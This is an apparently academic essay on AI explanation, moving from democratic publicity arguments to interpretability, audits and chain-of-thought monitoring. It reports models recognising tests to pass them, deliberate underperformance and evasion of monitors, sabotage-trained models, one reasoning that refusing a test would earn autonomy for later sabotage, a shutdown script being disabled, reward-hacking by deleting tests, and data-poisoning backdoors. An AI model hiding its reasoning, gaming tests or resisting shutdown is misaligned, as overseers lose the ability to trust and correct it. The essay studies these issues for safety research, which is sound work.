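Some philosophers would reject Lazar's stronger claim that if you can't tell whether others are treating you as an equal, they aren't. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* argues that our best theories of legitimacy probably make it depend on some things that people cannot feasibly know, which is a problem for that claim. Suppose a council allocates housing in secret for ten years, and an archive later shows that it followed fair rules every time. It seems more natural to say that the council treated residents fairly and gave them no way of knowing it. But the duty of publicity doesn't need the stronger claim,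 because residents who cannot tell a fair council from a corrupt one will not know when to vote it out.

### What the public would need to know

Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community, so he does not ask for an explanation of every decision. An institution has to be able to explain its decisions when asked, and it can often do so by explaining the decision system as a whole. It does not have to adapt the explanation to each citizen's abilities, because citizenship also makes some demands on people.

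He asks that the institution be able to state the rules it applies and any changes it made to them so that a computer could apply them. It should disclose the data used to train the system, so that people can judge whether it is proper evidence for such decisions. It can show that it treats like cases alike by using counterfactuals that vary a person's race and keep everything relevant the same. It should also know how fragile its results are, for example whether an equally accurate model would have reversed many of them. It needs an audit trail that identifies who made each choice and traces their authority back to the public, and it must disclose the value judgements that designers built into the system.

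An explanation of a single output leaves out much of what the public needs to know about a policy. In March 2025, for example, the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", under which an AI tool searches foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. In Pamuk's hypothetical example, a student learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have kept her visa if she had removed two phrases from her posts. Other students could act on that, but mainly by censoring themselves. To judge the policy, the public would need to know how officials defined support for terrorism, whose speech they used as training examples, and how they weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a real sympathiser.

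Pamuk calls an answer to such questions a system-level justification. It defends the system's purpose, what its designers chose to optimise, and how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards the public can argue about. She thinks Lazar relies too much on checking systems against standards that already exist. Her evidence is the British grading algorithm of 2020. The education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. Yet almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

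The case is less damaging to Lazar than it looks, because he treats good ends as a separate requirement. On his view, a system can have legitimacy and authority and still be unjustified. He also wants the system's value judgements on the public record so that people can object to them. But Pamuk is right that an institution could give a complete account of its procedures and leave out what made people angry. A public explanation should therefore include who gains and who loses.

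### Public reason, and the charge of rationalisation

A related argument starts from public reason, or justification that citizens can accept. The philosopher John Rawls made this idea central to his account of liberal democracy. Pamuk lists Jocelyn Maclure, along with Lazar, among those who think AI systems need explanations to be democratically legitimate. Maclure would legally require any organisation that chose to automate decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities to show that it could explain and justify those decisions.

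A common reply is that human minds are opaque too. People often make up their reasons after deciding, so if we accept a judge's stated reasons, it seems unfair to demand more of software. Maclure answers that this compares a single mind with a single neural network and ignores the institutions in which people reason. A judge may not know her own motives, but she has to hear both sides and write an opinion, and her decision can be appealed. Lazar similarly argues that an institution can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated like cases alike, without anyone analysing an official's private motives. Maclure adds that social and institutional answers to opacity are often more trustworthy than technical ones.

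*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* goes further, holding that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, whoever or whatever produced them. This goes too far, because an institution can have a respectable reason for each decision and still choose its targets on other grounds. As Pamuk recounts, the government first explained the visa revocations by citing a 1952 immigration statute, and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. A records check might be a good reason to revoke a visa, but to find out whether it was the real reason, someone would have to check whether students with similar records who had posted nothing about Gaza also lost their visas. Such comparisons are the best protection against rationalisation, and they require access to many decisions.

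Publishing a reason also constrains later decisions. If an agency says it refused someone because of undeclared savings, others can ask why it accepted an applicant who had hidden twice as much. A post-hoc explanation of a neural network's output does not constrain the network in this way. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* likewise denies that human and automated decisions are equally opaque.

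Perhaps outsiders could supply the reasons instead. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* questions why decision-makers must give their own reasons when other people can find an explanation in the surrounding habits and norms. Investigators have often exposed an injustice without a confession, but they need evidence, and a secret system gives them little.

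### Reasons in place of supervision

The public cannot watch most of the people who act for it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that administrative agencies, company boards and trustees have expertise and wide discretion, so nobody can check each decision as they make it. The law makes them give reasons instead. In American administrative law, whether a decision is lawful can depend on the reasons the agency gave for it. Kolt and colleagues suggest similar requirements for AI systems too complex to supervise directly, which might have to give legally valid justifications for their decisions.

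Kolt and colleagues claim only that reasons can partly make up for the lack of oversight, and even this depends on someone having the power to reject bad reasons. Agencies take care over their reasons because a court may send the decision back. A language model can easily produce a plausible legal argument for almost any output, so without a reviewer, a requirement to give reasons would mostly generate paperwork. Kolt and colleagues also warn that current explanation methods, including monitoring a model's chain of thought, are often unreliable in showing why it produced an output.

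Karlan and Kugelberg extend their criticism of a right to explanation to rights grounded in public reason. Such a right may well be superfluous against a government agency that already has to give reasons under administrative law, but this is less plausible for a private platform. Whether the duty can be satisfied depends on what it requires. Perhaps nobody can explain a large neural network in terms that citizens can accept, but an agency can explain why it uses the network, what it tested and who is responsible.

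Medicine provides the best case for a better approach than requiring explanations. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replies to Maclure by defending medical AI that nobody can explain, at least when the risk is lower and its performance has been rigorously tested. The paper also supports a role for administrative bodies in evaluating it. Lazar can accept much of this. He thinks people tolerate opacity in medicine because trials can verify that a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. These conditions often don't hold when a government predicts behaviour or a platform ranks the news. A regulator that approves an opaque diagnostic tool still exercises power, so it would owe the public its reasons for approving the tool.

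The dispute is also partly about who is owed an explanation. Lazar calls his argument complementary to Vredenburgh's, which rests on the individual's interest in informed self-advocacy. An institution could owe the public an account of its decision system even if no individual had a right to an explanation of her own case.

### A fraud score, a platform and a lender

The extent of the duty depends on who is governing. Lazar distinguishes between power exercised in the public's name, on its behalf, and only with its permission.

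A welfare agency acts in the public's name and uses public money and legal powers, so it owes the public a full account of its decisions. If it gives every claimant a fraud score and investigates the highest two percent, that account includes why it chose two percent and how many honest people it expects to investigate. If a contractor built the score, the agency also has to show who authorised the contractor's choices. Such an account can reveal that a government had no right to apply a rule, as in Lazar's example of the averaging rule in the Australian welfare algorithm.

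Content moderation is harder to classify because platforms are private companies, but governments have made them the main enforcers of online copyright. A platform is not liable for hosting pirated material if it blocks the material promptly. Since platforms mainly want to avoid costs and liability, their algorithms predictably remove too much, and Lazar says that platforms are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation. Because they do a job that a public authority might otherwise do, he thinks they exercise power on the public's behalf and must meet nearly the same standards as a government.

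Lazar doubts that it helps a platform much to reply that its users agreed to its terms. Companies can use the data people share to draw inferences about others who never agreed, and consent means little when people have no reasonable alternative. Even if a well-run alternative existed, the first platform's carelessness would be acceptable only because the other platform did careful, expensive moderation.

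He extends the argument to areas such as disinformation, where platforms often govern because no state does. This extension is less secure, because if nobody authorised a company to decide which political claims people may see, explaining its procedures will not give it authority, although the explanation might persuade voters to regulate it. The extension also needs a limit. A gardening forum that deletes posts about cars is not filling a gap left by the state, and its members can easily go elsewhere.

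A private lender normally needs the public's permission to lend, and must be able to show that it has it. Lazar says the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to it, depending on the case. So a lender that considers how long applicants have lived at one address would owe the public evidence that it obeys the law, but probably not a defence of that rule. A refused applicant has a stronger claim than the public to the lender's reason for the rule, because she needs it to look after her own interests.

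This would change if most lenders bought their scores from one company. That company's choices would determine who could borrow at all, much as the owner of COMPAS can influence bail across the country. Lazar emphasises concentration when he explains why AI increases power, and concentration seems to matter more here than whether the company is public or private. He also suggests that browsing history should not affect creditworthiness, so he evidently thinks the public has some say over what information even ordinary lenders may use.

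### Gaming, and disclosure without power

If the welfare agency announced that it investigates claims above €900 a month, dishonest claimants would ask for €890. Lazar accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but argues that such gaming is mainly a problem for explanations to decision subjects. The public can receive its explanation through representatives. Armed forces that use AI, for example, should not explain their decisions to the enemy, but should explain them in a secure setting to those who oversee them for the civilian population.

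This solution requires citizens to trust the overseers, although publicity was meant to let them judge for themselves, so it should cover as little information as possible. The agency can keep the €900 threshold secret and still publish who approved the score, what kinds of records it uses, and how often the agency investigates innocent people in each part of the country. None of this would help anyone hide fraud. Some apparent gaming is also harmless. If claimants learn that late income reports raise their scores, they may start reporting on time, which is what the agency wants.

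A more serious objection is that the public may be fully informed and still be unable to act. Ananny and Crawford, whom Pamuk cites, argue that transparency can be ineffective against power if citizens cannot sanction officials. Pamuk adds that the experts who can interpret technical disclosures are often the contractors who built the system.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was unusually open about the tool that its child welfare staff use to help decide which families to investigate. It published much of its data, explained its methods, and commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study. Researchers still disagreed about whether the tool was biased. Its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting the predictions, and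 one critic argued that the tool discriminated against the poor. According to Pamuk, the county lacked a public forum in which officials had to defend their goals to the families most affected.

The British grading algorithm affected a very different public. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and people could trace the pattern of lost grades to those choices. After protests, the head of the examinations regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. Pamuk credits the system-level justifications, but they were probably not the whole cause. Many families had received bad news at the same time, and they had votes and press attention. Parents under investigation by a child welfare agency are fewer, often poor, and unlikely to know one another. Foreign students who lose their visas cannot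 vote, so a public explanation will help them only if citizens object on their behalf.

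## Explanation as a means to safety

An explanation can protect people who never receive it. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network was more accurate on the test data than a second model, which learned readable rules. The second model produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

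Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors, when asked about the rule, thought it was probably a true pattern. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so most asthmatic patients had probably gone straight into hospital. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, and that aggressive treatment brought their risk below that of the general population. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

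More testing of the same kind would not have caught the fault. The test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data, so the dangerous pattern made the predictions more accurate. The network had probably learned the pattern too, but nobody could see it there, and Caruana worried about other bad patterns that the rule-learner had missed. The team replaced the network with logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum much like the lender's formula. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one weight.

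In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) used a newer readable model and found that heart disease and chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. He considers the model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Anyone checking a model for faults therefore has to know what people will use it for.

### The argument in premises

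The safety framing applies the same reasoning to far more capable systems. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Tests of behaviour cannot cover every situation in which people will use a model.
2. A capable model may behave differently when someone is testing it.
3. Evidence about how a model reaches its outputs can reveal faults that tests miss.
4. Developers should therefore gather such evidence and let it inform whether and how they deploy a model.

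Few people would dispute the first premise for language models, which can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built automated testing tools because models can behave in far more ways than its researchers can test by hand. These tools cover more situations, but a model will still meet some that nobody thought to include.

The second premise was speculative until recently. In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers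 found a direction in the network's activity associated with recognising a test, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the measured rate rose to roughly 8 percent.

That figure was enough to show that the 0 percent provided no reassurance, which the tests alone had not revealed. It is only a rough estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and changing a network's activity may disturb other things as well.

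This kind of explanation is for developers and auditors, who judge it by the faults it helps them find. The safety argument does not entitle anyone to reasons for a decision. If behavioural tests could find every fault, someone who cared only about safety would not object to a completely opaque model, but Vaassen still would, because people could not plan their lives around its decisions.

### Searching for planted faults

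To test the third premise, researchers need models with faults they already know about. Marks and colleagues built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way training awards points, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model with a set of auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger test of the same kind, reports that three of the four teams found it.

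*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar exercise. It reports that several teams found the planted fault, and that some of them made productive use of tools for looking inside the network. This is encouraging, but it does not show that those teams would have failed without the tools.

Exercises with human teams are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again. Researchers have therefore used language models as investigators. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

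Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 such targets from one base model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Some learned their behaviour from sample conversations, others from documents that described it. Each model then received either weaker or stronger training not to confess. The investigator, a small Claude model, could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

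| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many generated openings that the target's reply has to begin with | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the network's activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

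The three best tools only elicit revealing outputs from the target, without examining the network's internals. Tools that read or alter the network's activity raised the average success rate on some of the easier targets from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had received the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

Individual cases show why. One target was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and by chatting alone, the investigator noticed this in only 1 of 16 attempts. When it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a method that breaks a network's activity into patterns that people can recognise, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because the patterns pointed towards regulation and criticism of government. With generated openings, it succeeded in 15 of 16. But evidence from inside a network does not explain anything until somebody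 forms the right hypothesis about it. Another target cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The autoencoder picked out patterns related to the format of competition problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

These results support searching more cleverly, and they give weaker support to searching inside the model. They may also overstate how well every method would work in a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours researchers train in deliberately may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. The investigator also knew there was something to find, which a real auditor does not.

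In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could tell saboteurs from benign models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, added two benign versions, and ran a light form of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

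The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they disappeared when it condensed thousands of conversations into a report, because all five models also misbehaved in more diffuse ways. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. None of the three had learned to hide its behavior, so the experiment sets a minimum standard for audits. It reveals little about models that conceal their aims or behave well whenever they notice a test.

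In one of the conversations, an auditor who saw only the model's actions would have judged its conduct perfect. Someone pretending to be an employee demanded that the model deploy another AI system outside the company without authorisation. The model looked up the override code he had cited, found that it did not exist, and refused. But in its chain of thought it had written that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and that if this was a test, refusing would build trust and earn it more autonomy for sabotage later.

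### Why a chain of thought can be evidence

Many safety researchers consider a model's chain of thought the most useful evidence they have about current models. The main statement of the case is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by about forty researchers at AI companies, universities and research institutes. It proposes that an automated monitor read the chain of thought and flag suspicious reasoning, so that someone can block the action or examine it more closely.

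The argument relies on how a Transformer works, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Each time the model writes a word or part of a word, information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only through the text, which the model reads again at the next step. A short calculation fits into one pass through the layers, but a long series of steps that each depend on the last has to go through the chain of thought at some point, much as a person doing long division needs paper.

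The worst harms may require more reasoning than a model can do without writing some of it down, as planning covert sabotage probably does. People can usually understand what the model writes because it learned from human language. On easier tasks, the model could manage without writing, so a monitor depends on its habit of thinking aloud. That habit has been informative so far, since models that cheat or follow malicious instructions often write phrases such as "Let's hack" first.

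Reading a model's reasoning can also clear it of suspicion. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like resistance. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The explanation is convincing because the researchers tested it by changing the supposed cause.

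A chain of thought may leave out part of the model's reasoning, so Korbak and colleagues claim only that monitoring it can catch some misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. They warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is poor evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning without writing it down.

### How training can spoil the evidence

A model's reasoning text is most trustworthy when nobody has trained the model to make it look good. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of what the reasoning looked like. A developer who sees a model planning to cheat will want to penalise such plans, but doing so can train the model to make its reasoning look good.

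Suppose a model earns 1 point if it makes a program pass its tests. An honest repair succeeds three times in ten, while deleting the difficult test always succeeds. The developer then penalizes the model 1 point whenever its chain of thought mentions deleting a test.

| What the model does | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward after it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 0.3 | 0.3 |
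| Deletes the test and writes that it will | 1 | 0 |
| Deletes the test and writes something harmless | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty on suspicious reasoning, training rewards cheating but gives the model no reason to hide it, so a monitor can catch it. Once the developer adds the penalty, the model earns the most reward by cheating and writing something harmless. The developer sees the suspicious reasoning vanish and may conclude that the cheating has stopped, but honest and dishonest runs now produce text too similar to tell them apart. Penalising the model for deleting the test would have avoided this, but the developer would have had to detect the deletion itself, and the monitor was useful in the cases where that is difficult.

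Training can also put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. If a developer trains final answers to please human raters, the chain of thought may change as well, because the same network writes both. Even using a monitor only to find and repair loopholes in training tasks could, over many rounds, favour models whose cheating the monitor misses. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes easy-to-run measures that developers can track over time, of how legible the chain of thought is and how much of the reasoning behind the answer it covers.

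Korbak and colleagues would accept training a model's reasoning if it dramatically improved alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly. Such training might make models reason more safely, but a developer may need the monitor to find out whether it has.

They also decline to recommend showing chains of thought to users. Users who read the reasoning might report problems in it, but the company would then have legal and reputational motives to train it to look respectable. Safety and openness conflict here. The earlier arguments for publicity support letting people see the text, but an auditor may learn more from text that the company never had to make presentable.

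### The case of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has reasoning that is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the new model is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. These results differ from OpenAI's earlier finding that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought.

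OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. The system card, the longer document a developer publishes about a model's testing, is less reassuring. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the card's statement that OpenAI's standard evaluations also show decreases, and The Stack quotes the card's description of a "substantial decrease" from previous models.

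OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument about long calculations, because if Astra has no secret code, it still has to write out the steps of a difficult plan.

But that argument depends on the design of the network. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more steps before writing anything. The experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra, since other companies may take the technique further until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,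 to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper that called monitorability fragile.

The overview presents Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but OpenAI's monitoring covers chains of thought as well as actions. If the flags relied on chains of thought, a model that revealed less in them would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Distinguishing between these explanations would require counting only flags based on actions.

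OpenAI credits part of the improvement to its grading during reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. The overview does not specify whether the graders saw the chain of thought, so it is unclear whether training put the kind of pressure on it that the table illustrates. OpenAI does call preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, and it concludes that the results make it more important to develop ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought.

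### A scan of the network, and its limits

The most ambitious alternative is to examine the network's internal workings. Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity, because developers grow these systems more than they build them and cannot predict what they will do. Behaviour is especially unreliable evidence about deceit. He compares asking a model whether it is honest to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may be informative but is not a reliable test.

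Dario Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably find problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers could then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working. As evidence that this is feasible, he cites Anthropic's discovery of over 30 million recognisable patterns, called features, in one medium-sized model. Researchers can also trace how features combine. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. But he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and researchers had traced only a small number of combinations by hand.

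In the essay, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He feared that powerful AI might come first. He also said that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. That is a reason to be careful with his optimism, but not with his argument about deceit.

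Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post he labelled a personal view. He does not expect current research, on interpretability or anything else, to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He still thinks interpretability is worth investing in as one of several defences.

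His most important reason is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers who find a mechanism for deception in a network know it is there. If they find none, they may have missed it, and it is unclear whether they would need to understand 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent to rule it out. One reader replied in the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that anyone who understood 99.9 percent could run only that part. Another answered that existing explanations account for about 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of models that they address. The proposal is sound in principle, but auditors are far from being able to carry it out.

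The more often an audit misses hidden objectives, the less reassuring a clean result is. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden objective and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it catches 60 of the 100, then 940 models pass and 40 of those have a hidden objective, so a model that passes has about a 4 percent chance of having one, down from 10 percent before the audit. If the audit catches only 20, the chance falls to about 8 percent. In Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest group of models, the average audit success rate was 22 percent.

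Nanda and Amodei disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Amodei writes that interpretability is not all or nothing, and that each advance improves the chance of finding problems. They differ mainly on what a future scan could justify. Amodei hopes it will play a central part in testing the most capable models, while Nanda expects that developers will always need other evidence. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda also objects to demanding rigour from behavioural tests but not from interpretability. Experience with planted faults supports Nanda so far, though it is evidence only about present tools.

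By December 2025, Nanda's team had accordingly given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and later judged that it had learned too little because it measured technical quality instead of usefulness. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction. 80,000 Hours quotes Nanda praising probes, simple classifiers that test a network's activity for one property, as a "really boring technique" that works. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarized him as saying that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

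Some readers of the team's post thought the team was giving up too soon. One argued that deep scientific discoveries rarely come from people who can name the application in advance, and that much of the field had stopped trying to solve alignment. Others replied that most progress is incremental. The team concedes that undirected research might produce the larger breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it. For a developer with a release date, the pragmatic approach has the better record, because it was used to repair a broken test on an actual model.

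### From evidence to release

The last step of the argument, from evidence to deployment, is loose because a developer can consider the evidence and still release the model. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to publish monitorability results in system cards and to weigh them alongside other evidence. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. A developer that adopts a design without readable reasoning should record why.

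Release documents have begun to include such evidence. Anthropic used the network's internal activity to correct a misleading test score for Sonnet 4.5. It has also cited its audits of several Claude models as evidence that they are unlikely to sabotage the company, which is why Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know what the audits could catch. For Astra, OpenAI measured how much a monitor could learn from the model's reasoning, and published the unfavourable result. It released the model based on its better alignment results, and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which Astra operates tools. Korbak and colleagues recommend weighing evidence in this way. But the second premise casts doubt on alignment results that come from testing behaviour, and evidence about the model's reasoning, which was supposed to make up for that, had become weaker.

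A stricter approach would require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a robust case based on such monitoring is not yet possible. Developers would have to keep the model's reasoning readable, or train another model to translate it. They would also have to establish that the model could not cause a catastrophe without using its chain of thought. Astra's results make both harder to show.

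In 2025, Amodei opposed making scans compulsory because nobody yet knew what a law should require. He preferred that companies be required to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. Disclosure would let outsiders compare companies, but they would still depend on each company's account of its own tests. One commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive without pointing to something it had done. A pattern of activity that alarms the engineers who found it may mean little to a regulator, or to an executive who wants to release the model, unless someone outside the team can repeat the analysis.

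## AI integrity as a third framing

When outsiders have to take a developer's word for what it found inside a model, one response is to make outside verification the main purpose of explanation, as Lee proposes in the working paper *AI Integrity* (2026). On this view, an auditor should be able to find out which values, evidence, sources and data a system used to reach a conclusion, whether or not the auditor approves of them. Lee calls what the auditor checks "integrity", but other writers use the word for different things.

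### Three meanings of the word

In computer security, integrity is one of three standard goals, along with confidentiality (keeping information secret) and availability (keeping systems running). In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer define integrity as a guarantee that nobody will modify data without authorisation and that people can verify every transformation of it. One of their examples of an integrity failure is a corrupted database file that forced the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights in 2023.

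Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply this idea to the most advanced AI models in *AI Integrity*, a report with the same main title as Lee's paper. They define a model as having integrity if it has no secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a political slant, or it might have a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour set off only by a trigger such as a particular phrase. Future models might also have "secret loyalties" and scheme for an attacker without any trigger. Security tools can flag altered code in ordinary software, but poisoned training data becomes part of what a model has learned. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion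 parameters.

In this sense, integrity depends on who authorised a change, not on whether the change was good. If a lender's managers openly order a model that rejects every applicant from one district, nobody has tampered with it.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "integrity" more broadly. They consider the whole arrangement in which people use a model, and they want errors to remain "visible, contestable, containable, and recoverable". They list five kinds of integrity.

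| Kind of integrity | What it concerns | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Whether users can see how good the evidence is | A system cites documents that do not support its claim |
| Control | Whether permissions hold up under attack | Instructions hidden in an email take over an assistant |
| Temporal | Whether a system stays safe over time | False content enters its memory and later passes for knowledge |
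| Organisational | Whether an institution can audit and intervene | Reviewers have no time or authority to challenge outputs |
| Ecosystem | Whether the wider supply of information stays diverse | Models learn from other models' output and lose rare facts |

Kasneci and Kasneci offer this as a way to organise known problems and give no new data on how common they are. They also present all five as part of safety. Only Lee presents integrity as an alternative to the existing framings.

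### The Authority Stack

Lee uses the term "Authority Stack" for the four layers that need protecting: a system's values, standards of evidence, preferences among sources and selection of data. A system has integrity if nothing has corrupted, contaminated, manipulated or biased these layers, and outsiders can verify that.

Suppose a lender asks a language model to assess loan applications. The top layer is the order in which the model ranks values when they conflict. Lee takes ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, power and universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and nature. The model might put the security of the lender's money above the welfare of applicants. The second layer covers ten types of evidence, from systematic reviews to popular opinion. The model might give more weight to repayment statistics than to an applicant's account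 of her circumstances. The third layer covers ten types of source, from international bodies to anonymous posts. The bottom layer is the data that enters the reasoning, which may or may not include the applicant's rent payments.

In Lee's model, higher layers constrain lower ones. Lee intends this as a way to analyse a system, not as a description of how language models work. Lower layers can also affect higher ones, as when training data shapes a model's values. The testable claim is that a coherent system's preferences about evidence and sources will match what its values would predict. Lee proposes an index of this match and says the layered model needs revision if scores stay near 0.5, the level expected by chance.

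Values may legitimately influence how a system treats evidence. If a medical system puts patient safety first and therefore requires stronger evidence, its values explain the influence and make it predictable. Lee contrasts this with "authority pollution", in which the influence is hidden or inconsistent, or distorts facts in ways the values do not justify. The paper's one documented case is from 2024, when Google's Gemini generated pictures that showed Nazi-era German soldiers and the American Founding Fathers as racially diverse. According to Lee, the value of inclusivity had overridden historical fact.

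The case does not fit the definition well. Inclusivity explains the pictures, and a system that drew them that way every time would be consistent and predictable. The pictures were wrong because they were false, which people discovered by comparing them with history. Lee accepts that the line between pollution and legitimate variation is not always clear. But if drawing the line requires checking whether the output is true, applying the framework means assessing more than the process.

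A further difficulty is that Lee derives the data layer from the other three instead of measuring it independently, on the hypothesis that they determine which data a system selects. Pollution like Gemini's is a mismatch between the data a system uses and the data it should have used. A derived layer would match the others by construction, so an auditor would need a separate record of the data to find a mismatch. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) acknowledges that current commercial interfaces do not supply one.

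### How the forced-choice tests work

In the same companion paper, Lee tested the top three layers in eight models. Each prompt named two competing items, such as security and universalism, and specified a professional field, a level of severity and a deadline. The model had to invent a concrete dilemma that fit, then choose between two options, each representing one of the items. Ten items make 45 pairs, and with seven fields, three levels of severity and three deadlines there are 2,835 conditions. Lee ran each condition in five versions, each with a new dilemma written by the model, and counted how often the model chose each item.

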